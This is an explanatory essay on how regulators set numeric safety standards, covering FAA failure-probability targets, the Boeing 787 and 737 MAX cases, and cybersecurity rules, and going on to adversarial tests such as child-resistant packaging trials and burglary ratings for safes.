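The manufacturer estimates the length of the average flight, including the time spent climbing, cruising and landing, from its own plans and from experience with similar aircraft. Some failures are dangerous only during a short part of a flight, and the circular doesn't allow their probability to be averaged over the whole flight. Suppose a failure would be catastrophic only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which is within the target. The FAA instead divides the probability by one hour, and the result, 5 × 10^-9 per hour, misses the target.

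Weather and other outside events enter as further probabilities. For ordinary icing the figure is 1, because the aircraft has to cope with it. For a tailwind above 10 knots at takeoff or landing, the circular lists 10^-2 per flight from older guidance and 3 × 10^-3 from a Dutch study that FAA sponsored. For air colder than -70 °C it has no accepted figure, so a manufacturer must justify one or assume that the cold is certain. (The circular also gives no probability for crew error, software error, the need for evacuation equipment or sabotage.)

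The circular can list very different figures for the same event. For a flight that needs the stall warning, it lists 10^-2 from in-service observation and 4 × 10^-6 from the Dutch study, a 2,500-fold difference, without indicating which to use. If the warning were not working on one flight in 100,000, it would be missing when needed on 10^-7 of flights by the first figure and on 4 × 10^-11 by the second. Where that loss would be catastrophic, the system would miss the target by a wide margin under the first figure but comfortably meet it under the second. The influenza rule has a similar problem with its two comparators, but their figures differ by only a few percentage points.

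The tolerance is also wide. A result up to three times the target can count as "on the order of" 10^-7 or 10^-9, so 3 × 10^-9 may pass. For 10^-5, the factor is two. The FAA may accept more in particular cases, because component data are rarely precise enough for an exact answer. Carmakers get no such allowance on the head injury limit, but a crash laboratory measures a dummy's score directly.

### A worked example

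Suppose a system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and every flight lasts one hour.

| Situation | Calculation | Average probability per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks both channels before every flight | 10^-5 × 10^-5 | 10^-10 | Meets 10^-9 |
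| One channel can fail unseen between checks 1,000 hours apart | 0.005 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-8 | 50 times too high |
| 1 percent of failures disable both channels at once | 0.01 × 10^-5 | About 10^-7 | About 100 times too high |

When both channels are working at the start of every flight, the system fails only if both break during the same flight. If each channel independently has a 10^-5 chance of failing per hour, the chance of losing both on a one-hour flight is 10^-10, ten times better than the target. Longer flights reduce that margin. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 10^-4 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 10^-8 per flight, or 10^-9 per hour, which only just meets the target.

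If one channel can fail unnoticed, it may already be broken when the flight starts. Its chance of being broken rises from zero just after a check to about 1 percent just before the next, 1,000 hours later. The average is half a percent, the 0.005 in the table. To get back to 10^-9, mechanics would have to check the channel about every 20 hours, or about every 60 hours with the full factor of three as tolerance. A sensor that warned the crew as soon as the channel failed would solve the problem without the inspections, and the FAA prefers such a solution where it is practical.

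In the last situation, the two channels share a weakness, such as a common power supply, and a failure there disables both at once. The 10^-10 chance of two separate failures adds little to the total probability of losing both.

### Hidden failures

A fleet's average risk can be very low even when some of its flights are far more dangerous. After one channel fails undetected, one more failure would be catastrophic on any flight until the next inspection. The FAA tightened its rule in 2024 because such hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents, and the old rule had not stopped it from approving aircraft with this weakness.

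The new rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or else to minimize how long they stay hidden. If two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that adding further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk after the hidden failure is remote, and that the combined probability of the hidden failures doesn't exceed 1 in 1,000. That limit is the only numeric probability in the text of section 25.1309. The two-channel system with checks 1,000 hours apart exceeds it by a factor of ten.

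One example in the FAA's circular meets the one-in-a-billion target but still does not comply. A part that can fail without being noticed is checked only every 1,000 hours, and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of having failed by the end of that time. A second failure has a 2.5 × 10^-7 chance of occurring on a 2.5-hour flight. The chance of both is 10^-9 per flight, or 4 × 10^-10 per hour, but the 4 in 1,000 chance exceeds the limit for the hidden failure.

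The FAA first proposed applying the limit of 1 in 1,000 more widely, to any significant hidden failure that the manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover cases where three or four other failures also had to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA agreed and moved the wider version to the circular, where it is one way to show that a hidden failure doesn't last too long. Only the narrower version binds manufacturers, though both use the same number.

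### The assumption of independence

The multiplication in the worked example is valid only if the two channels' failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. In 1982 the FAA said that the most common difficulty in the analyses it received was the mishandling of events that were not independent. Some manufacturers had entered one failure in two places on a fault tree and then multiplied its probability by itself, as if it had to happen twice. Others had overlooked a shared supply of electricity, hydraulic pressure or cooling.

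The current circular describes three studies for finding such links. In a zonal analysis, engineers search the aircraft area by area for systems close enough to damage each other, such as a pipe that could leak onto both sets of wires. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that an outside event, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, could hit. In a common mode analysis, they look for mistakes that could affect both channels, such as a manufacturing error or a mechanic fitting the same part wrongly twice.

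These studies rely on engineering judgement because statistics can't answer the question. For the two-channel system to stay within 10^-9, fewer than about one failure in 10,000 can disable both channels. To check that directly, a manufacturer would need to observe about 10,000 failures. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take about a billion hours of operation, roughly as much as confirming the 10^-9 target itself.

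The ban on catastrophic single failures partly protects against wrongly assuming that failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure. A shared power supply whose failure would be catastrophic therefore breaks the rule whatever its failure rate, even if the calculated rate for the whole system is below 10^-9. An engineer can apply this rule using a wiring diagram, without failure data.

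The FAA makes exceptions when the failure would be catastrophic only in extremely rare outside conditions, or when any experienced person would agree that the failure would not happen. Manufacturers can't use a probability calculation to prove the second point. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) said that even extensive experience without a failure "can never be enough".

### Why testing can't confirm the target

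Suppose a tester wants to be 95 percent confident that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. If the failure rate is constant at λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(-λT). With λ at 10^-9, that chance falls to 5 percent when T is about 3 billion hours, so the system must run that long without failing. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. If one failure occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

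In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument about software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 over ten hours, a standard about ten times stricter than the circular's. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and they thought a test budget would rarely cover more than ten copies.

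Butler and Finelli also considered projecting the failure rate from the usual cycle of testing a program, fixing the faults found and testing again. They measured how fast the rate fell in data from an earlier experiment and extended the trend. After the programmers had removed one fault, a program failed on 98 percent of its inputs; after six, it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. But to meet the target, a system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. On the projected trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

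Slow systems were the exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. This doesn't help much with a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use and can't be tested much faster than that.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether separate teams could write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote any faulty one, much as spare hardware channels cover for a broken one. The calculated reliability would be excellent if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could show independence at such low failure rates. The problem also affects hardware, as the two-channel example showed, though engineers can check whether two channels share a power supply.

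Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that if society sets safety requirements as numbers, somebody has to demonstrate rigorously that a system meets them, and that developers of the most critical software did not usually do this. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the reliability that anyone could claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

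Others were more hopeful. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, combined failure predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and reported that the method could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. That result is useful, but it claims less than a demonstrated failure rate of 10^-9. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepted that testing can't establish rates low enough for aircraft electronics. But he questioned whether the software has to be that reliable, since other safeguards may keep its failure from causing an accident and engineers can correct faults once they appear.

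Bishop's reply seems the most useful of these for a regulator because it applies the target to the whole system rather than the component, as section 25.1309 does. But someone still has to show that the other safeguards work when the software fails, which raises the question of independence again.

### What makes the target work anyway

A manufacturer can't test a whole system to a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, but it can test a single channel to 10^-5 per hour. For 95 percent confidence, that takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 100 channels running for about four months. The design then has to ensure that only a combination of such failures is catastrophic. The manufacturer calculates the system's failure rate from the channel rates by assuming that the channels fail independently. The single-failure rule and the three studies exist largely to protect that assumption.

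Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate reliability accurately only if few components interact and their joint failures are simple to model. They wanted designers to build systems with this calculation in mind. A numeric target can encourage this, because it is harder to show that a complex design meets it.

Under the circular, manufacturers with poor component data are expected to build in extra caution or show that their conclusion doesn't depend on the doubtful figure. The 1982 version suggested using a military handbook to estimate the reliability of electronic equipment without an adequate service record. Once the aircraft is flying, data on the individual parts soon accumulate. In the fleet that flies 60 million hours, each of the two channels would fail about 600 times at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, so the manufacturer would find out early if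 the true rate was 10^-4.

The FAA can challenge all this because it must approve the design before sale, as the FDA must with influenza tests. The FAA's approval is called a type certificate. The agency encourages the manufacturer to agree with it early on about the failure conditions, their categories and the method of analysis, when changing the design is still fairly cheap. An FAA engineer can then ask where a failure rate came from or why two pipes run through the same bay.

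The certificate also controls how airlines use the aircraft. If the calculation assumes that someone inspects a part every 500 hours, the manufacturer must, where necessary, make that inspection a mandatory maintenance task. Airlines did such inspections before 2024, but section 25.1309 did not then require manufacturers to establish them. An aircraft manufacturer can rely on some of its assumptions because the law requires airlines to keep to them, whereas the kettle maker in the invented rule had no way to make a family boil water as the laboratory did.

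In a talk to other researchers, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) asked what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". He set aside bad faith and regulatory capture, so his concern was with careful analyses by honest people.

In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another 787 battery overheated on a flight in Japan and forced an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000.

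The FAA grounded the American 787s the same day with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in aircraft it has already approved. The planes stayed out of service until Boeing redesigned the battery installation that spring. To issue a directive, the agency must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It doesn't have to prove that the true probability of failure is above the target, so it can act after one or two events, long before anyone could measure the rate.

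After investigating the Boston fire, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training on checking the assumptions and data behind safety assessments of new technology. The FAA says the 2024 circular contains that guidance.

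## Hazards for which aviation rules give no probability

The FAA circular that sets a target of 10^-9 per flight hour for catastrophic system failures gives no probability for four other potentially fatal hazards, though the agency regulates all of them.

| Hazard | Why the circular gives no probability | What the FAA requires instead |
|---|---|---|
| Crew and maintenance error | The FAA doesn't consider such estimates feasible | Evidence that people will notice the problem and can deal with it in time |
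| Mistakes in developing complex systems | Nobody can test every state of the system | A development process that gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse |
| Failure of evacuation equipment | The FAA could not define suitable scenarios | Particular design features or reliability tests |
| Sabotage | The definition of an external event excludes it | Separate security rules |

### Crew and maintenance error

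An aircraft's safety analysis often relies on someone acting, such as a pilot shutting down a failed system. Under the FAA circular, the manufacturer should check that the warning appears in every situation that needs it, that people will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do the right thing in time. The manufacturer consults pilots, mechanics and specialists in human performance, and may need simulator or flight tests for complicated cases. But the circular says estimating the probability of crew or maintenance error is "not currently considered feasible".

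If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the person acts correctly, which in effect sets the probability of a correct response to 1. Otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

Whether pilots respond correctly to a fault can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the pilots respond. If they always respond, the fault adds nothing to the catastrophic risk. If they fail one time in 100, the fault causes a catastrophe once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

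### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS responded to a false reading from one sensor by repeatedly moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled when its nose was high.

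Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the control column, immediately trim away the remaining force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other effects of a false reading that the crews who crashed faced, including a vibrating control column that warned of a stall and alerts about airspeed and altitude.

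On these assumptions, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The target was therefore 10^-5 per hour instead of 10^-9, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply, so a function that relied on one sensor could comply. Indonesia's investigators noted that the classification also meant Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree for the condition.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later increased the movement MCAS could command in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

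The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, and landed safely. Whether the fault was catastrophic therefore depended partly on the crew, and an analysis that assumes the crew will respond correctly can't account for that.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can counter it with the control column alone. These changes made the aircraft less dependent on a quick response from pilots, so nobody had to estimate how often pilots would respond quickly enough.

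The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a fault can produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how those systems can fail. The FAA also can't delegate the review of a safety assessment to a manufacturer's staff until the FAA itself has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

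The FAA circular also follows the Act's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers can measure response times in a simulator, so the reform added a number to the evidence, but the evidence still doesn't include a probability of error.

### Mistakes in complex software

Software doesn't wear out, so a mistake in a program is there from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing or direct inspection as a way to find such mistakes in simple systems. For complex systems, it accepts "development assurance", a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product.

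The FAA recognises DO-178, a software standard published by the industry body RTCA. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect an error in it could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly its tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
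|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No code coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program lowers the nose if a stall is near, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. At level C, one test with all three conditions true can be enough, because it runs the command. Level B needs a second test, in which the program does not lower the nose. Level A needs at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three in which a different condition is false each time and the other two are true. Testing every combination would take eight tests. With ten such conditions, level A needs at least 11 tests, and testing every combination would take 1,024.

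None of this produces a failure rate. DO-178C warns that engineers can't use a software level as a failure rate in a safety calculation. The target for a catastrophic failure is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one. Level A has only two more objectives than level B and requires more independent checking, but nobody has shown that this extra work makes failures 100 times rarer.

The levels also depend on the severity classification, so a mistaken assumption about pilots can lower the standard for the code. And code can correctly implement a bad requirement. When MCAS received a false reading, it did what Boeing had specified. The FAA wants manufacturers to check that requirements are complete and correct, but that's harder than checking that the code meets them.

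### Slides, brakes and engines

The FAA excludes escape slides and emergency lighting from its probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It sets other numeric standards for them. Under section 25.810, each slide installation must deploy and inflate five times in a row. If one attempt fails, the manufacturer must correct the cause and start the series again.

The test is statistically weak. A slide that works 90 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of passing, and one that works 55 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance. The obligation to find and fix the cause of any failure probably improves safety more than the requirement for five successes does.

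Manufacturers must also show that a full load of passengers and crew can leave a larger airliner within 90 seconds, in darkness and through no more than half the exits. A full demonstration uses volunteers in a prescribed mix of ages and sexes. The evacuation time depends heavily on human behaviour, but the rule can still set a numeric limit because it fixes the scenario. The test doesn't predict how often people will have to evacuate.

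Some mechanical failures are also outside the probability requirement. The FAA considers both the frequency and the outcome of a single brake failure "indeterminate", because it could happen in so many circumstances. A separate rule therefore requires that no single failure more than double the braked stopping distance. Other rules cover engines that throw fragments through their casings and certain flight control jams. The FAA adopted the rule on jams partly in response to an NTSB recommendation that an aircraft be able to land with a control stuck at any position the control can reach, unless such a jam is extremely improbable.

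### Sabotage and electronic attack

The circular's definition of an external event covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and "other similar intentional acts".

Some of the separate security rules are numeric. A reinforced cockpit door must withstand an impact of 300 joules, about the energy of an 80 kg person running into it at 10 km/h, and a steady pull of 250 pounds on the handle. The rule includes no estimate of how often anyone will try to break in.

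Electronic attack is a newer hazard. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018), a summary of a European industry standard, notes that existing safety processes "have not had to consider intentional disruption". Modern aircraft exchange data with maintenance laptops, airport networks, satellites and passengers' devices, and an attacker might get in through any of them. The FAA concluded that its existing regulations, including section 25.1309, were inadequate for electronic attacks.

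Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has dealt with cybersecurity through special conditions, which are rules written for one aircraft design with an unusual feature. According to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the FAA issued 68 of these cybersecurity conditions between 2013 and 2022, and each took about 170 hours of staff time. They have generally required the manufacturer to isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to the systems needed for safe flight, and set up procedures to maintain the protection.

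Manufacturers can show compliance by following DO-326, which sets out a security process, and DO-356, which describes methods for carrying it out. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020), guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts both and outlines the process:

1. List the systems and data that need protection, and the routes an attacker could take to reach them.
2. Work out how a successful attack would affect safety.
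3. Combine the severity of that effect with the difficulty of the attack, given the existing protection.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, add protection, test it and assess the risk again.

The testing may include attacking the system as an adversary would. The assessment uses the difficulty of an attack where an ordinary safety assessment uses probability, but EASA gives no scale for difficulty and no fixed pass mark. It says a "major" effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

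In August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing most of its special conditions with a permanent rule, section 25.1319. A manufacturer would have to identify and assess the risks from all "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", reduce them as necessary for safety, and provide instructions for maintaining the protection. The term covers malware but not physical attacks or jamming. The FAA expects manufacturers to analyse how likely an attacker is to exploit each weakness, but it proposes no maximum likelihood. FAA officials would decide whether the manufacturer had done enough.

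The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, when GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) described what it would do "if finalized". Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported in June that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval. The FAA published another special condition the same day, for Honeywell's changes to the Boeing 757-200. The FAA also orders specific fixes to aircraft already in service. In February it required locking features on network interfaces in certain Bombardier aircraft, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

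European guidance comes closer to a numeric limit on successful attacks. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR* (2025) covers how aviation authorities manage their own information security, not aircraft design. Under this guidance, safety specialists set a "target likelihood" of a successful compromise, which is stricter for more serious consequences, and an acceptable level of uncertainty. Security specialists then estimate the likelihood achieved, and the two groups repeat the process until the target is met. EASA does not give a figure for the target.

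There is little evidence from which to estimate the probability of a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronics. GAO found no reports of one. If a mechanical part had never failed over many hours of flying, engineers could use that record to calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. The lack of reported successful attacks, however, may only mean that nobody capable has tried. A second GAO report from 2026, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, published in September, found that weaknesses in text-messaging systems could let someone send pilots a false cancellation of their clearance.

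### When the FAA stops using probabilities

The FAA may give no probability for crew error, software and sabotage because their frequency depends on somebody's choice or on an unknown design error. That explanation doesn't fit brake failures and broken engines, for which the FAA also gives no probability.

The explanation also fails because the circular gives probabilities for flights that need a stall warning and for takeoffs and landings with a strong tailwind, even though pilots' decisions affect both. Pilots make those decisions on millions of flights, and researchers can count the results.

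The FAA seems not to set a probability when it can't define the event narrowly enough to count, or can't observe enough cases. This is often because the event depends on a person's choice or a design error. The agency often sets a number for something else instead, such as stopping distance or evacuation time. Sabotage is harder still to put a probability on, because a saboteur can respond to the protection. A count of attacks from before the airlines reinforced their cockpit doors might be a poor guide to attacks afterwards.

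### The case for estimating anyway

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does use probabilities of human error. SPAR-H, a method developed for it and published in 2005, starts with a 1 percent chance that an operator will misdiagnose a problem, then multiplies it by factors for stress, time pressure and other conditions. Having barely enough time multiplies the chance by 10, extreme stress by 5 and a highly complex situation by 5. When all three apply, the chance of misdiagnosis is about 72 percent, after an adjustment that keeps the result below 100 percent.

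That figure is rough, but it might have been enough for MCAS. Suppose the sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours, and the result is catastrophic unless the pilots respond correctly. To meet the 10^-9 target, the pilots could fail to do so at most once in 10,000 false readings. Even SPAR-H's starting figure is 100 times that rate. An analyst whose estimate was wrong by a factor of ten would still have concluded that the aircraft needed a second sensor or a less powerful MCAS.

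The usual objection to these estimates is that analysts disagree. When researchers compared several estimation methods with how real crews performed in a Norwegian nuclear simulator, the predictions varied considerably between methods and between teams using the same method. This disagreement is a good reason not to use the estimates to prove compliance with a target as small as 10^-9, but a weaker reason to ignore them when they point to a problem.

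For software, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 2012 to estimate the probability that a simple program contains no faults. Suppose a complex control system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its simple backup contains any fault. They showed that the chance of both failing on a given demand is then at most 1 in ten million, without assuming that the two programs fail independently. Someone still has to justify the 1 in 1,000, largely by judging how carefully people wrote and checked the backup.

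For deliberate attacks, the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller have used break-even calculations, which avoid estimating the probability of an attack. Suppose a security measure costs $40 million a year and would stop half of all attacks, each of which would cause $10 billion of damage. The measure pays for itself if attackers would otherwise strike more than once in 125 years. An official can judge whether that is plausible without naming an exact rate. But the calculation assumes that every attack stopped saves the full $10 billion, which overstates the benefit if the attackers then find another way in.

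## Standards tested by people trying to defeat the product

A law can set a numeric limit even when the hazard is an intelligent opponent, although the FAA sets no probability for sabotage. Since the 1970s, US law has set one for medicine bottles, which are tested by having small children try to open them. Safes and smartcards also have numeric ratings based on attempts to break into them. For nuclear plants, US regulations describe the attacker that guards must be able to defeat, though the public description contains no numbers.

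| Standard | What it fixes about the opponent | Who bears the risk beyond that | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant packaging | Age, number of children, ten minutes, one demonstration | Families | Federal law |
| Burglary-resistant safes | Two testers, permitted tools, minutes of work | The owner or an insurer | Voluntary rating, which an insurance contract can require |
| Smartcards | The total effort an attack takes, in points | Card issuers and cardholders | Voluntary certification, which a buyer can require |
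| Nuclear plants | Skills, types of weapon and vehicle, inside help | The government and the public | Federal law |

### Child-resistant packaging

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 applies to aspirin, most prescription pills, turpentine and many other household substances. It bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) from requiring a particular package design, so the agency must use a performance standard. Under the definition in the eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, a package must be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults to use properly, but it need not keep out every child.

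The Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) tells testers what to do and even what to say:

1. Recruit 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, in fixed proportions by age and with nearly equal numbers of boys and girls. No more than ten may come from one site, and no tester may handle more than 15.
2. Seat two children together somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. Hand them identical packages and say, "Please try to open this for me."
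3. Give them five minutes. They may bang or pry the packages, watch each other and talk about what they are doing, but neither may try the other's package. The tester must not offer a reward or call it a game.
4. If either child has not succeeded, open another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how.
5. Tell any child who hasn't used their teeth that they may, and give the pair another five minutes.
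6. Afterwards, warn the children never to open such packages by themselves.

At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten. For packs that hold each pill separately, only the 80 percent requirement applies. A child counts as having opened one of these packs after getting to more than eight pills, or to the number that could seriously harm a 25-pound child if that is lower.

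The demonstration stands in for a child having watched a parent open the bottle, which is probably common. The panel's age range is harder to defend, because the Act protects children up to their fifth birthday but the panel stops at 51 months. This leaves out the oldest protected children, who are presumably the best at opening things.

### Working through the decision table

The test once required a fixed panel of 200 children (Federal Register, 1994). Since 1995, testers have started with 50 children and added more only if the result is unclear. The table shows how many children in total may have opened the package at each stage.

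| Children tested so far | First five minutes: pass | First five minutes: fail | Full ten minutes: pass | Full ten minutes: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

Suppose 5 of the first 50 children open a bottle within five minutes, and 4 more open it after the demonstration. The totals of 5 and 9 are both between the pass and fail figures, so the tester recruits another 50 children. Of these, 3 open the bottle before the demonstration and 2 more after it. The totals are now 8 and 14 out of 100, and the bottle passes. It kept out 92 percent of the children before the demonstration and 86 percent overall.

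The table reduces the testing needed for packages that are clearly good or clearly bad. On the ten-minute count alone, a package that 10 percent of all children could open would pass after the first 50 children about 62 percent of the time. If 20 percent could open it, it would pass at that stage about 5 percent of the time and fail about 6 percent, so the tester would usually need more children. By the end of testing, it would pass roughly half the time.

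Unlike the influenza rule, this one has no confidence bound, so a maker can get a borderline package through by luck. Results probably also vary more than calculated here, because the 50 children are tested in 25 pairs, and a child who succeeds can show the other how.

### The adult test

A bottle that nobody could open would pass the child test, much as a language model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak. The regulation therefore also requires a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or over and 70 percent of them women. Each adult works alone, with only the instructions printed on the package, and has five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90 percent must succeed at both.

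An adult who can't open the first package then tries two ordinary caps. If the adult can't open those either, the tester drops that person from the panel, so the people with the weakest hands don't count against the maker. For these people, the Act lets a maker sell one size in an ordinary package, with a label saying it is for households without young children.

Before 1995, the adult panel was aged 18 to 45. In the Federal Register (1995), the CPSC explained that packages that were easier for adults to use properly would be used more. A bottle can do well in tests with nursery school children but protect nobody at home if a grandparent leaves the cap off because it is too annoying to use. The adult test indirectly measures that risk.

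### Why the packaging test is repeatable

Two laboratories testing the same bottle should get similar results, even though children think, experiment and copy each other. Each laboratory can recruit children who have never seen the bottle, and this year's four-year-olds are unlikely to be much better at opening bottles than last year's. No child tests more than two packages, and the two must be of different types. The limits on testers and sites prevent a single unusually encouraging adult or dexterous nursery class from deciding the result.

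The children also don't pass on what they learn, except to the child sitting next to them. If a three-year-old in Ohio works out how to open a bottle, children in Texas are no more likely to open theirs, whereas anyone can copy a jailbreak posted online. Children as a group therefore don't get better at opening a package the longer it is on sale, so a pass from ten years ago still means about what it did then.

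The test does not represent every child at home. A child who thinks the pills are sweets may try for longer than ten minutes, and may have several days to practise. But the regulation explicitly allows for some children opening the package, so parents still have to keep the pills out of reach.

### Burglary-resistant safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) developed UL 687, the main US standard for burglary-resistant safes. It measures how long a safe holds out against a skilled attack, because burglars can learn from one another and buy the same model to practise on. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) divides safes into classes by the tools used and the parts attacked. A TL-15 safe must resist tools on its door and front face for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. A TRTL-30 safe must also resist cutting torches, and the TL-30X6 test covers the body as well as the door.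 The highest class UL (2009) lists is TXTL-60X6, whose test adds explosives and lasts an hour.

The minutes are "net working time", which means the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer. If testers work for six minutes, stop for ten to discuss what to try next, and then work for another eight, they have used 14 minutes of net working time, and a TL-15 safe must hold out for one more. Excluding the pauses makes the test stricter and probably more consistent, because a safe doesn't score better when its testers need longer to think.

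The standard also defines success. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* says that the testers win if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole all the way through the door or front face. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says that two testers take part and may use only the tools permitted for the class. For a lesser UL rating for home security containers, American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* lists hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet.

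A standard can specify the testers' tools more easily than their skill. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* says that UL uses the same tools and "usually the same group of testing engineers" for TL-15 tests. That should make the results repeatable within UL, but it doesn't make them reproducible at another laboratory, where more skilled engineers could break into the safe sooner with the same tools.

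UL also sets some design requirements. A TL-15 safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, and its walls must be equivalent to at least an inch of steel. Testers attack only the door and front of a TL-15 safe, so without the wall requirement a maker could pass with a strong door on a weak box. Some carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the side of the car that the small overlap test hit.

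A rating in minutes is useful because it can be compared with the time other protections take to work. If an alarm brings the police within 20 minutes, a jeweller can reasonably choose a TL-30 safe over a TL-15. The rating doesn't have to predict how often burglars will come or whether they would eventually succeed. Its main weakness is that tools improve. A safe that passed in 2011 keeps the same label, though burglars may now use tools that nobody sold then.

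No general law requires shops or homeowners to buy a rated safe. UL 687 is an American National Standard, reaffirmed in February 2020 according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), but that status doesn't make it compulsory. However, an insurer may require a TL-rated safe for certain levels of cover, and the owner is then bound by contract to have one.

### Scoring an attack on a smartcard

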